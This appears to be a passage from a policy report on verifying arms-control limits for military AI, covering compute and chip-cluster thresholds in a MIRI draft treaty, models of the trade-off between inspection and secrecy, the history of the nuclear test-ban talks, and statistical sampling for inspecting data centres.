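| Cap on compute or training runs | Operations in a run, or chips in a cluster | Large data centres, their power supply and chip sales, but not the calculations | A run above the cap, or an unregistered cluster | Most development of advanced commercial AI |
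| Duty to notify | An event, such as an exercise or a training run | Whether a notice arrived, and any event that others detect themselves | A missing, late or false notice | Companies that must report to their governments |

The ban on AI authorising a nuclear launch is the easiest restriction to accept. It affects almost no civilian work, involves only the nine nuclear-armed states, and requires something most of them probably want anyway. But Lamberth and Scharre doubt that an adversary could observe whether a state was complying with limits on AI in nuclear command. The word "authorise" could also still allow the case that worries Kimball, in which a commander under pressure picks from a machine's options. A drafter could require that two named officers see the underlying warning data and be able to reject the machine's advice. An inspector could look for evidence of this, but only inside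 a command post, which no state is eager to open.

Rules on use are easier to check when the conduct happens in public. Lamberth and Scharre suggest rules for how uncrewed warships behave near other vessels, including how an armed one signals that it is about to escalate. Another navy could see a ship break these rules regardless of what software was steering it, but could not be sure that the ship would behave the same way after the next software update.

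To ban a type of weapon, drafters have to define it by its purpose or its physical features. The blinding-laser protocol defines weapons by purpose, covering those "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. The same approach could ban drones designed to attack people without an operator's approval, but their owner could claim to have designed them for something else. Lamberth and Scharre therefore suggest banning all small armed drones, regardless of how capable their software is. Several Cold War treaties similarly restricted whole classes of missile because it was hard to tell which ones carried nuclear warheads.

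A ban based on physical features is easier to verify, but armies would have to give up their remotely piloted drones too, which the war in Ukraine has shown they value highly. Governments may therefore be least willing to sign this kind of ban. It would also leave millions of civilian drones in circulation, and a soldier can arm one in a workshop.

A numerical cap limits a weapon without banning it, and it suits large objects that take a long time to build. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited warships by displacement and named the ships its members had to scrap. A modern version might allow each side 200 armed uncrewed aircraft heavier than 600 kilograms, whether autonomous or remotely piloted, so that nobody had to inspect their software to tell them apart. The parties would have to decide whether a dismantled aircraft counts and how to treat a new model weighing 599 kilograms. A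 cap also does not limit quality. If better software lets one operator direct ten aircraft instead of one, the force becomes far more capable with the same 200 aircraft.

A cap on compute applies earlier, before anyone has built a weapon. Lamberth and Scharre see it as an advantage that chips are physical objects, and that somewhat imperfect controls could still work because a violator would need a great many chips. But a cap would do little to restrict finished models, which people can copy, leak or steal, or the small programs that guide drones. Its burden would also fall mainly on civilian companies.

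A duty to notify lets each party do what it likes, provided that it tells the others first. This makes a breach simple to establish. If a satellite photographs a large exercise of uncrewed aircraft and no notice has arrived, the other side does not have to work out what software the aircraft were running. The duty only works for events that outsiders can detect. A government would also need a domestic law requiring its companies to report to it, as Triolo said of the American-Chinese incident channel.

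### The MIRI draft as a model of wording

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, provides a full treaty text with commentary on each article. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the draft's premise is that superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely lead to catastrophe. The draft targets superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, rather than military AI as such. Armed forces could keep using existing models and could develop autonomous weapons, as long as they respected the draft's limits on training and research. The commentary proposes excluding image recognition from the definition of AI as obviously safe, although drones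 need it to find targets.

Its wording is still useful to a drafter of military limits, because it turns a vague aim into quantities that an inspector can count. The draft has three thresholds for training:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, nobody may train a new model.
- Above 10²³ operations, nobody may give further training to a model that existed before the agreement. This limit is lower because many such models are already public and nobody can recall them.
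- Above 10²² operations, a party must report the run in advance, hand over the code for review, give supervised access to the data, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors.

The language model in the earlier example, at 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, would exceed the highest threshold by a factor of about six. Chips can do arithmetic faster with shorter, less precise numbers, so a developer might claim that such operations should count for less. The draft requires the parties to count either the actual operations or their equivalent at a standard precision, whichever is higher.

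Computing operations leave no visible trace, so the draft also restricts chips. It requires each party to keep every "covered chip cluster" in a declared facility. A cluster is covered if it has more total computing capacity than 16 H100 chips (about 15,800 trillion operations a second) or more total memory (1,280 gigabytes). Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, are in servers whose links together carry more than 25 gigabits a second, or are networked to work on a task together. Three servers with eight H100 chips each in one building would therefore need to be registered.

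Scher and colleagues chose a threshold of 16 H100s partly because an unregistered cluster of that size would be poorly suited to breaking the main prohibition. Under favourable conditions, it would reach 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Sixteen H100s also cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the threshold would affect almost no private individuals. A lower threshold would be safer but harder to enforce. The researchers judge that a site with 10,000 chips is probably fairly easy to find, while one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

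The original definition counted only computing capacity; the memory limit was added later. In April, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explained that a cheater could divide a large training run among many small groups of chips, each below the registration limit, and connect them over the internet. The draft already forbade this, since it treated chips that work together as one cluster. But inspectors who found a single group would see a lawful number of chips, and its owner could deny that it was connected to the others. Training takes memory as well as speed, so a memory limit reduces what each unregistered group can contribute.

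MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of such a scheme and requires five times as many groups, which would make the scheme harder to hide. The estimate comes from a simulation that extends published results to scales nobody had tried, so the exact figures are uncertain.

The amended text also shows how easily a revision can leave inconsistencies. The article on registration still describes a covered cluster by computing capacity alone, and exempts groups with less than 16 H100-equivalents. A group with modest capacity and a large memory is therefore covered by the definition but apparently exempt under the later article. A group of exactly 16 H100s, the number in two ordinary eight-chip servers, is neither above the limit nor below it. These flaws do little harm in a research draft, but in a treaty, a party accused of cheating would cite both passages in its defense.

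### How a compute cap ages

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do than how much compute goes into it. They use compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. The substitute gets worse with time, because engineers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with fewer operations. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years a cap must fall to

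original cap ÷ *r*ᵗ

to bind as tightly as it did at first. Take a cap of 10²⁵ operations. If the need falls threefold a year, the cap must come down to 10²⁵ ÷ 9, or about 1.1 × 10²⁴, after two years. If it falls sixfold, the cap must come down to 10²⁵ ÷ 36, or about 2.8 × 10²³. Negotiators who left the figure at 10²⁵ would in effect have raised the cap nine times or 36 times.

Both rates come from published estimates for language models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites a 2024 estimate of 2.83 a year, which means the compute needed halves every eight months. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reports a 2025 estimate of about six for modern models, but uses three in its own calculation to be conservative.

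The true rate could lie well outside that range. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for models that had matched an earlier model's ability with less compute. The reductions ranged from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold a year, but the paper calls the method "quite unreliable" because it had so few cases. *The Closing Window* (2026) puts the range of published estimates at threefold to sixtyfold a year. At sixtyfold, a cap of 10²⁵ would have to fall to about 2.8 × 10²¹ after two years, below the level at which monitoring begins under the MIRI draft.

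Researchers also dispute what causes the improvement. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues that two innovations may account for most of the gains between 2017 and 2023: the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both save more compute in large runs than in small ones, so part of the measured progress may reflect the growth of training runs rather than a steady supply of new ideas. If so, a cap that kept runs small would stay effective for longer than the historical rates imply. The argument relies partly on extrapolation, so basing a treaty on it would be risky.

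Progress may also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years' progress at the usual rate. A cap lowered on a fixed timetable would not keep up with such a jump. Military tasks may also have their own rates of progress. Lamberth and Scharre report that the compute needed for a standard image-recognition test halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021, which is about a 2.5-fold reduction each year.

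Like the limit on operations, the limit on chips becomes outdated as training grows more efficient. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the 16-chip threshold would have to fall below two chips after two years, and inspectors would be searching offices and homes. Scher and colleagues conclude that a compute cap cannot last unless the parties also restrict research into more efficient training. This would greatly widen the agreement, which would have to govern what scientists study as well as what companies build. A few researchers with ordinary computers are also much harder to find than a data centre.

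### The remaining clauses

An agreement also needs a way to change its thresholds. In the MIRI draft, the head of a technical body can alter a threshold at once if delay would endanger security, but the change lapses after 30 days unless a council approves it. The council starts with two members, the United States and China, and each has a veto. Either could therefore keep an outdated cap in place by withholding approval. A drafter could reverse this default by including a yearly reduction that applies unless both governments agree to stop it. The draft's general review conferences, held every three years, would be too infrequent for this, since at a threefold annual rate a fixed cap would become 27 times looser between conferences.

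A military agreement would have to define terms that the MIRI draft does not need, such as "armed", "autonomous" and "human approval". The Treaty of Versailles did not define "war material", and what the term covered was still unsettled when inspections began. An annex of worked cases might help by stating, for example, whether an officer who approves a list of forty targets in the morning has approved the fortieth strike that afternoon.

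The baseline declaration gives inspectors a starting point. Under the MIRI draft, each party has 120 days to submit a register of its covered clusters, listing each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. The party must update the register at least every 90 days and announce any chip transfer 14 days in advance. A cap on platforms would need a similar list of aircraft or ships. Even a false declaration can be useful, as North Korea's was in 1992, because it commits a government to figures that others can test.

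Classified sites are a minor matter in the MIRI draft but would be central to a treaty on military AI, because most of the restricted activity would take place at sensitive sites. Scher and colleagues expect that armed forces and intelligence agencies may refuse any monitoring of their data centres, even those not used for AI. They propose more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors there, and concede that other parties may consider this unfair. In a military treaty, a generous exception for these sites could leave inspectors with little to inspect.

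The text must also cover people and places outside the government's own forces. The MIRI draft makes each state responsible for every "entity within its jurisdiction", which includes contractors. The draft's restrictions on research go further because work can cross borders. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that employs someone in a second to operate chips in a third. Each of the three states would have to stop its part of the work.

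Allies raise a similar difficulty, since a state could train a model in a friendly country's data centre or station surplus drones on its territory. The MIRI draft bars unauthorised sales of chips to states outside the agreement. It also suggests a special arrangement for Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips. This would be modelled on the IAEA's inspections of Taiwan's nuclear plants, which take place although Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A platform cap would need its own rule on whether weapons based abroad, or operated jointly with an ally, count towards the total.

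Finally, the drafter must decide how the agreement ends. New START had a fixed term and expired with nothing to replace it. The MIRI draft has no end date, but a state may leave if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, a formula common in arms control. It must give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and must surrender or disable its covered clusters before leaving. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this last requirement goes beyond the precedents they found. A government leaving to rearm has little reason to obey it, and North Korea accepted sanctions rather than return to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The notice period may be more useful, if inspectors can stay until it ends. A large training run can take as little as three months, so a state that expelled inspectors on the first day could finish several runs before its withdrawal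 took effect.

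## Deciding how much access inspectors get

A government may turn inspectors away even when it has nothing forbidden to hide. Suppose a foreign team visits an air base to check that the drones there wait for an operator's approval before they strike. The team needs to see the drones, their software and the control room. It will also see how many crews are on duty, which radio links they use and where the base stores its fuel, all of which would help an enemy attack the base.

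*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this trade-off is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though doing so would save both sides money. An agreement needs enough openness for the inspecting state to catch cheating, but not so much that it would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. For some weapons, no level of openness meets both requirements.

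### When no level of access satisfies both sides

Coe and Vaynman's model has two states bargaining over something both want, such as influence in a region. State B may arm in secret, and state A wants to prevent it. Each round has four steps:

1. A offers B a share of the prize, or turns to conflict, meaning war or an arms race.
2. B decides whether to admit monitoring, then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also leads to conflict.
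3. If B accepts, it decides whether to arm. An attempt costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*, in which case A learns of the new weapons.
4. If the attempt fails, A detects it with probability *τ*, which is higher when B admits monitoring.

Without an agreement, B arms, and A either puts up with it or turns to conflict. Under an agreement, A gives B a larger share and withdraws it on catching B arming. B will comply only if

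*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλ*(*W* − *V*) − *k*

Here *δ* is how much a state values the next round compared with this one, and *S* is the value the agreement saves. *W* is what B would get once armed, and *V* is what B would get if the agreement collapsed. The left side is the reward B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

Suppose, for illustration, that the prize is worth 1 a round and *δ* is 0.9, so it is worth 10 over all rounds. Conflict would leave A with 5 and B with 3, and destroy the other 2. Once armed, B could get 8. An attempt to arm reduces B's payoff by 0.1 and succeeds one time in five. B then complies if A has at least a 31 per cent chance of detecting a failed attempt. If attempts succeeded three times in ten, A would need at least a 56 per cent chance.

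The parties can do without inspectors when satellites and spies alone give each side a good enough chance of detecting cheating by the other. Coe and Vaynman cite the Washington Naval Treaty, which had no inspections. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty thought inspection unnecessary for counting them. Armies and air forces were harder to count, but Britain resisted inspections of its own forces because they would have revealed how weak those forces were, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". British ministers feared that France would then stop believing their promise to defend it.

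Suppose that A's own intelligence gives it only a 20 per cent chance of detection. B must then admit inspectors, who also learn things that would help A in a conflict. The prize must be large enough to give A at least what it would get by attacking B while B is open, and B at least what it would get by expelling the inspectors and arming. With the numbers above, the prize cannot satisfy both sides once inspections raise A's payoff from conflict beyond about 6.1. The outcome therefore depends on how much military advantage A gains over B as detection improves.

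| Advantage passing to A with every 10 points of extra detection | Detection that A needs | Most detection that B can safely allow | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 34 per cent | 76 per cent | Agreement possible |
| 0.5 | 48 per cent | 42 per cent | No agreement |

A needs better detection in the bottom row because the inspections have weakened B, which gives B more reason to arm.

If inspections revealed only whether B was arming, an agreement would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat, because B could open itself completely to inspection at no risk. Coe and Vaynman reach the same main results in an online appendix, where both states can arm.

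The model leaves out false alarms, which ambiguous software would probably cause often. Coe and Vaynman accept that frequent false alarms would make agreements harder to sustain. The model also leaves out agreements that restrict civilians to make monitoring easier, such as a ban on all small armed drones or a cap on compute. Their historical evidence is suggestive but broad. The arms races they examine account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

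### Where military AI falls

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask which technologies make the trade-off between inspection and secrecy severe. They consider how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology, and how easily an observer can tell its military use from its civilian use by how it looks, how it is made and deployed, and how quickly it can be converted. Inspectors need closer access when the two uses are hard to tell apart, and that access exposes more unrelated secrets when the technology has many uses. Vaynman and Volpe classify 24 technologies this way, counting some more than once because the technologies changed over time.

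| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use is easy to recognise | Best prospects: long-range missiles since 1970 | Limits checked by satellites and spies, or by restricted inspections: warships, aircraft |
| Military use is hard to recognise | Limits with intrusive inspections: nuclear material | "Dead zone": drones, cyber weapons, recent biotechnology, space systems since 1970, motor vehicles |

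States reached almost no agreements in the dead zone. The exception is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

Long-range missiles show that a technology can move from one category to another. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because Soviet space rockets and military missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets had grown larger and visibly different, and the two governments agreed to limits without inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe argue that the rockets had become easier to tell apart. If Vaynman and Volpe are right, governments that want limits on AI may have to deliberately separate military systems from civilian ones, since better sensors would not be enough.

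Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone, because signs of its purpose lie inside the software and because it will spread through armies and economies. This is a forecast, since their cases did not include AI. They excluded technologies that only form part of a weapon or improve one.

Vaynman and Volpe's criteria give different answers for different kinds of military AI. Small autonomous drones belong in the dead zone, where they already place drones in general. A large training cluster is easy to recognise as a computing site but hard to identify as a military one, because the same chips may serve both a chatbot and an intelligence agency. AI in nuclear command has few uses, which should make inspection less risky. But a nuclear command post contains some of a state's most valuable secrets, so it is more useful here to ask what else an inspector would see, as Coe and Vaynman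 do.

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what states do rather than what they own. The rules Lamberth and Scharre propose for uncrewed warships are an example. Under such limits, however, other states can respond to a breach only after it has done its damage.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. It asked for seven visits a year, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would accept three at most.

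Both governments had changed their positions several times. According to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*, the United States suggested 20 inspections in 1960, while the Soviet Union offered three and then withdrew that offer in 1961. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, explained that the American figure had dropped from a range of 12 to 20 to a range of eight to ten. Khrushchev believed that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had already settled for two to four. Dean denied it, and the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* notes that no interpreter was present at the relevant conversations.

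The figures of three and seven visits both looked precise, but neither came from a technical finding. Suppose that seismographs recorded 50 unexplained tremors a year, one of them a secret test, and that inspectors chose sites at random. Three visits would find the test 6 per cent of the time and seven visits 14 per cent. If better instruments cut the unexplained tremors to ten, the chances would rise to 30 and 70 per cent. In practice, inspectors would pick the most suspicious tremors and do better. But these calculations do not show how large a chance of detection is enough. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes each number as a government's political judgement about how much doubt it could tolerate.

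In his letter, Kennedy disputed where inspectors could go and where to put automatic seismic stations, as well as the number of inspections. He offered reasonable precautions against spying on the way to a site, but Khrushchev maintained that more than three visits would amount to espionage. In April the press reported a British and American plan that would average slightly more than four visits a year, though Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban* includes an American denial that the two sides had discussed a specific number. In July Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections. The treaty signed the next month banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where verification didn't require inspectors, and left underground testing legal.

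### Why better monitoring can make agreement harder

Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, applies this history to an imagined agreement under which the United States and China must declare every training run above a set amount of compute. Laboratories and data centres would keep tamper-evident records, which a joint secretariat would check against lists of chips. He assumes both governments want warning of each other's progress. If either expected a lasting advantage from getting ahead, it would have little reason to join.

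He argues that better analysis of the records would help both inspectors and spies. Inspectors might use a list of when chips were busy to confirm that nobody had exceeded the limit. Spies who combined the same list with satellite images and data on hiring and electricity use might learn how often a laboratory runs experiments, how reliable a country's chips are and how quickly the state could mobilise them in a crisis. The inspected state also has to consider what a future AI system could extract from records its rival has stored.

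Daley expects this to produce a loop in which fear of spying leads a state to release less data, leaving its rival less certain that it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement then use that uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. He compares them to opponents of the test ban, who pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion in a large underground cavity. The danger was real, but its importance depended on assumptions that nobody could confirm.

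In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, better analysis improves detection but also increases the advantage that passes to A. If that advantage grows fast enough, an agreement that was possible before no longer is. It is unclear whether it would grow that fast. Daley offers an argument but no measurements, and the test-ban talks are an example in the other direction. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*, from March 1963, linked advances in detection to Washington's willingness to accept fewer inspections. Seismographs record ground vibrations and very little else of military value, whereas records of chip use contain a good deal. The effect of better monitoring on an AI agreement may therefore depend on what data the monitors collect.

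### Ways to reveal less

Managed access lets inspectors in under rules that shield unrelated secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed INF inspections anywhere, at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised they could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms either. According to Coe and Vaynman, the two sides reached agreement only after the Americans narrowed their demands to terms that included permanent access to a single missile factory. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe likewise limited where inspectors could go and for how long.

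The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a host to cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers during a challenge inspection. Inspectors can still search for nerve agent under these restrictions, because the chemicals stay where they are. In an inspection of military AI, the computers would hold the evidence, so the host and the inspectors would have to agree beforehand on which files, tests or logs the inspectors could see.

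Some instruments are designed to reveal a single fact. The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the longer-range SS-25, which looked identical from the outside (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one. Nuclear warheads emit neutrons, so inspectors could tell which missile was in a closed canister by measuring the radiation coming through it, without opening it or learning how the warheads worked.

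Fujimoto and Benz point out that AI has no equivalent, since methods for reading a model's internal workings are still inconclusive. Engineers have proposed devices for data centres that could still check something narrower, such as whether a group of chips has been working on one large task. These devices would indicate the amount of computing, but not whether the resulting model could choose targets.

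Both governments also have to trust the instrument. The host may suspect it contains a hidden transmitter, and the inspectors may suspect the host has rigged it to give the answer the host wants. One precaution is to build several identical copies and let the inspectors choose some at random to take apart and others to use. Daley adds that the inspected state should be able to check what the equipment collected, kept and passed on. He cites research that measured and reduced information leaks of this kind in six limited tasks, but notes that nobody has shown this would work across a whole agreement against a hostile state.

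Neutral inspectors could in principle see everything and report only whether a state was complying. But Coe and Vaynman warn that the inspectors may not be impartial and that a rival's spies may join them, as American agents reportedly did in the UN inspections of Iraq. The Soviet Union raised the issue of impartiality during the test-ban talks, when it opposed putting a worldwide detection system under a single administrator and asked for a three-man board instead. A neutral body for AI would also need experts who understood the most advanced systems, and many of them work for American or Chinese companies.

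### Scoring verification

Wan, Miars and colleagues tried to measure how demanding the verification in 31 arms control agreements was in *Trust but Quantify*, which came from the same two-day research sprint at Uppsala as the count of 128 treaties. They scored each agreement from 0 to 100 on the number of checking mechanisms, the depth of access, the independence of inspectors, whether inspections start automatically, the provisions for national technical means, and how many stages of a weapon's life the checks cover.

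| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I (1991) | 58.69 |
| New START | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 |

The ranking depends on the weight given to each feature. The Uppsala group gave a weight of 2 each to the number of mechanisms and the depth of access, and 1.5 each to automatic inspections and coverage of a weapon's life. It gave less weight to independent inspectors and national technical means because it considered them part of the institutional setting. An online tool lets users choose other weights.

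The choice of weights can reverse the ranking of two treaties. Suppose one scores 8 out of 10 for access and 2 for independence, while the other scores 2 for access and 8 for independence. The first averages 6 and the second 4 if access counts twice as much as independence, but the order reverses if independence counts twice as much. The group's finding that treaties with many members have weaker verification may partly reflect its weights, because those treaties are more likely to use independent inspectors. The low weight for national technical means is also debatable, since some Cold War missile limits relied on them entirely. The decimal places imply more precision than these judgements can support.

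The scores, like the count of treaties, describe the treaties' provisions rather than their results. They are most useful for showing large differences, such as the gap between New START and the Biological Weapons Convention, which would probably remain under any reasonable choice of weights.

### Political will and technical difficulty

Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but *Trust but Quantify* attributes the exceptions to the politics of the negotiations. Trachtenberg (2025) goes further in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, arguing that meaningful arms control is impossible because China and Russia want to overturn the existing order while the United States wants to preserve it. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues more modestly that both sides must be open to a deal before it matters whether anyone could enforce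 one.

If Trachtenberg's argument were right, the Soviet Union would not have signed several arms control treaties, because it also opposed the order that the United States defended. Coe and Vaynman reverse the usual explanation, arguing that domestic critics can block agreements only because neither side dares to offer inspections intrusive enough to satisfy those critics.

The best evidence that technology matters in its own right comes from 1979. In June the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, which limited long-range missiles, but the same leaders failed to agree on a ban on anti-satellite weapons, which their governments were discussing at the time. Vaynman and Volpe trace this failure to the technology, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and the Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to include the American space shuttle.

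Leaders can change their minds about how dangerous inspections are. In the mid-1980s the Soviet leadership decided that its generals were resisting INF inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Inspections that had seemed intolerable became acceptable, even though the missiles had not changed. Deciding how much access to allow is therefore partly a political judgement, and a government that wants an agreement will probably judge the risk to be smaller.

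An agreement seems to require political will, while the technology determines which limits willing governments can agree on. The United States and China have not yet shown that they want limits on military AI that inspectors could check, so their talks provide little evidence about whether verification problems would prevent an agreement. Even if they did want such limits, nobody has a method for inspecting small autonomous drones that both would be likely to accept.

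Daley recommends that scientists from rival countries start testing monitoring methods together before governments commit to positions. He cites as a precedent an international group of seismologists that spent two decades developing ways to detect nuclear tests, a pace he considers far too slow for AI. Governments used the group's work in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which covers underground tests and allows on-site inspections. The treaty has still not entered into force because several states, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

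## Checking declared computing facilities

Inspecting a declared data centre is a smaller task than searching a whole country. Inspectors start from the baseline declaration and check that the listed chips are present, did the work their operator reports, and did nothing else.

Suppose a state has declared a site with 100,000 H100 chips in 12,500 servers, under an agreement that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. The procedure below comes from technical proposals, a few laboratory tests and arithmetic.

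### Counting and identifying the chips

Inspectors count the servers, then open some of them and compare the serial numbers inside with the declared list. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, though it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. A broken seal on a server shows that someone has opened it, and cameras at the exits record any equipment that leaves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) finds that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if they had access to the building. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds a practice from nuclear safeguards, in which inspectors visit a building during construction to check for hidden rooms.

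An operator could put a valid serial number on a weaker chip and send the real chip elsewhere. Inspectors can make this harder by disconnecting a chip from the network and timing it on a short calculation that a weaker chip could not finish in time. Baker and colleagues suggest using identifiers that are hard to forge and tracing random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction. Chips sold before the agreement would be harder to trace, because inspectors would have to reconstruct where they had been.

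Some checks can be done without visiting the facility. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes video inspection of data centres as relatively established, and lists a newer method that uses signal delay. A trusted server sends the chip a request and times the reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 kilometres from the server. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, and Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could reply from somewhere else.

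### How many chips to check

No team will want to open all 12,500 servers. Suppose the operator has removed or substituted 1 per cent of the chips, which is 1,000 of them. A chip chosen at random then has a 99 per cent chance of being in order, and the chance that *n* checks find at least one discrepancy is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

This gives about 90 per cent for 230 checks and 95 per cent for 300. The size of the stock hardly matters if it is large, so 300 checks would work equally well at a site with a million chips.

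The formula assumes that inspectors choose chips at random, that the list is complete and that every check is accurate. Inspectors can easily break the first assumption by accident. To save time, a team might open 38 random servers and check all 304 chips in them. If the operator has removed whole servers, the team has made only 38 independent checks, and its chance of finding a gap falls to 32 per cent.

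However many chips inspectors check, they cannot find those missing from the operator's list, because they draw their sample from that list. Errors in the checks themselves affect detection less. If inspectors recognise a substituted chip only four times in five, 300 checks still find a discrepancy 91 per cent of the time. But if they also wrongly reject one genuine chip in a thousand, an honest operator faces about a one-in-four chance of a false accusation at each inspection.

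The sample size should depend on what the missing chips could do. At 40 per cent of their top speed, 1,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ operations in about a month. A violator willing to wait nine and a half months might take only 100, or 0.1 per cent of the stock. Inspectors would then need about 3,000 checks for a 95 per cent chance of detecting the loss. Four quarterly visits of 300 checks each would give a 70 per cent chance, but the hidden run could be over before the fourth visit.

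### Testing the records of use

A chip can be at its declared location and still be used for forbidden work, so inspectors also need records. Baker and colleagues propose that operators declare their models, data and code, along with intermediate results and figures on how heavily the chips were used.

Hashes can stop an operator from rewriting these records later. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. It changes if anyone alters the file, and nobody can work out the file's contents from it. The operator hands over the hashes as the work proceeds and keeps the files. Inspectors later pick some hashes at random, and the operator must produce the matching files. A separate group of computers, called a trusted cluster, then repeats that part of the calculation to check whether the declared code and data turn the starting weights into the finishing weights.

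Inspectors need to repeat only a sample of the training. The 70-billion-weight language model from the earlier example took 2,000 chips three months to train. If its training is divided into 10,000 segments and 1 per cent of them are false, repeating 300 segments chosen at random has about a 95 per cent chance of exposing at least one false segment. Those 300 segments are 3 per cent of the original work, and a trusted cluster of 200 chips would finish them in about four weeks.

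Recomputation has technical weaknesses, though. The same calculation can give slightly different answers on different runs, because chips round numbers and may add them in a different order. Inspectors therefore have to accept an approximate match, which leaves some room for cheating. Baker and colleagues also warn that an operator might fabricate results that pass the test without having done the training. Further tests to detect this are still under development.

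Both sides must also trust the cluster. Baker and colleagues propose that the inspectors supply and guard the computers while the host controls the room around them and monitors what leaves it. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

### Accounting for the remaining capacity

Accurate records may still be incomplete. In a 30-day month, the 100,000 chips have 72 million chip-hours available. If the operator's verified jobs account for 68 million, the other 4 million might be repairs, faults and waiting time, or they might be a hidden training run. At 40 per cent of top speed, those hours would provide about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly six times the limit. This gap, though less than 6 per cent of the total, is therefore too large for this agreement at a site of this size.

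The operator can also overstate how long a declared job took. Baker and colleagues list possible signs of this: the declared work looks needlessly slow, the chips draw more power than the work requires, or their power use doesn't follow the pattern inspectors would expect. To look for these signs, inspectors need measurements that do not come from the operator.

### The Six Layers study

The study by Baker and colleagues, whose subtitle promises "Six Layers of Verification", is the fullest attempt to fit such checks together. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, issued it as a working paper without formal peer review. Its evidence is a literature review, 18 expert interviews and the researchers' own analysis. They break verification into four claims, which they call subgoals:

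- 1A: the declared work took place as described.
- 1B: the declared work obeys the rules.
- 2A: the declared facilities did no large undeclared work.
- 2B: the state has no large undeclared facilities.

If all four subgoals hold, no large violation has taken place. A state that wants to cheat will do so where it is least likely to be caught. If inspectors would catch a violation 95 per cent of the time under three subgoals and 30 per cent under the fourth, the whole system has about a 30 per cent chance of catching that state.

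A layer, in the study's terms, is a set of similar methods that together cover all four subgoals.

| Layer | How it works | What it depends on | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips run only approved system software and sign a record of their work | Secure designs, trustworthy suppliers and protection against tampering | Limited versions exist, but a capable state could probably defeat them |
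| Network taps | Devices copy a sample of the data passing between chips or servers, for comparison with the declared work | Devices that both sides have vetted; unencrypted traffic or shared keys | Some could be added to existing equipment; the strongest need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Meters outside the chips measure power, heat or electromagnetic emissions, and a trusted cluster repeats samples of the work | Good predictions of what each job should consume | Could be added to existing chips, but the methods are incomplete and imprecise |
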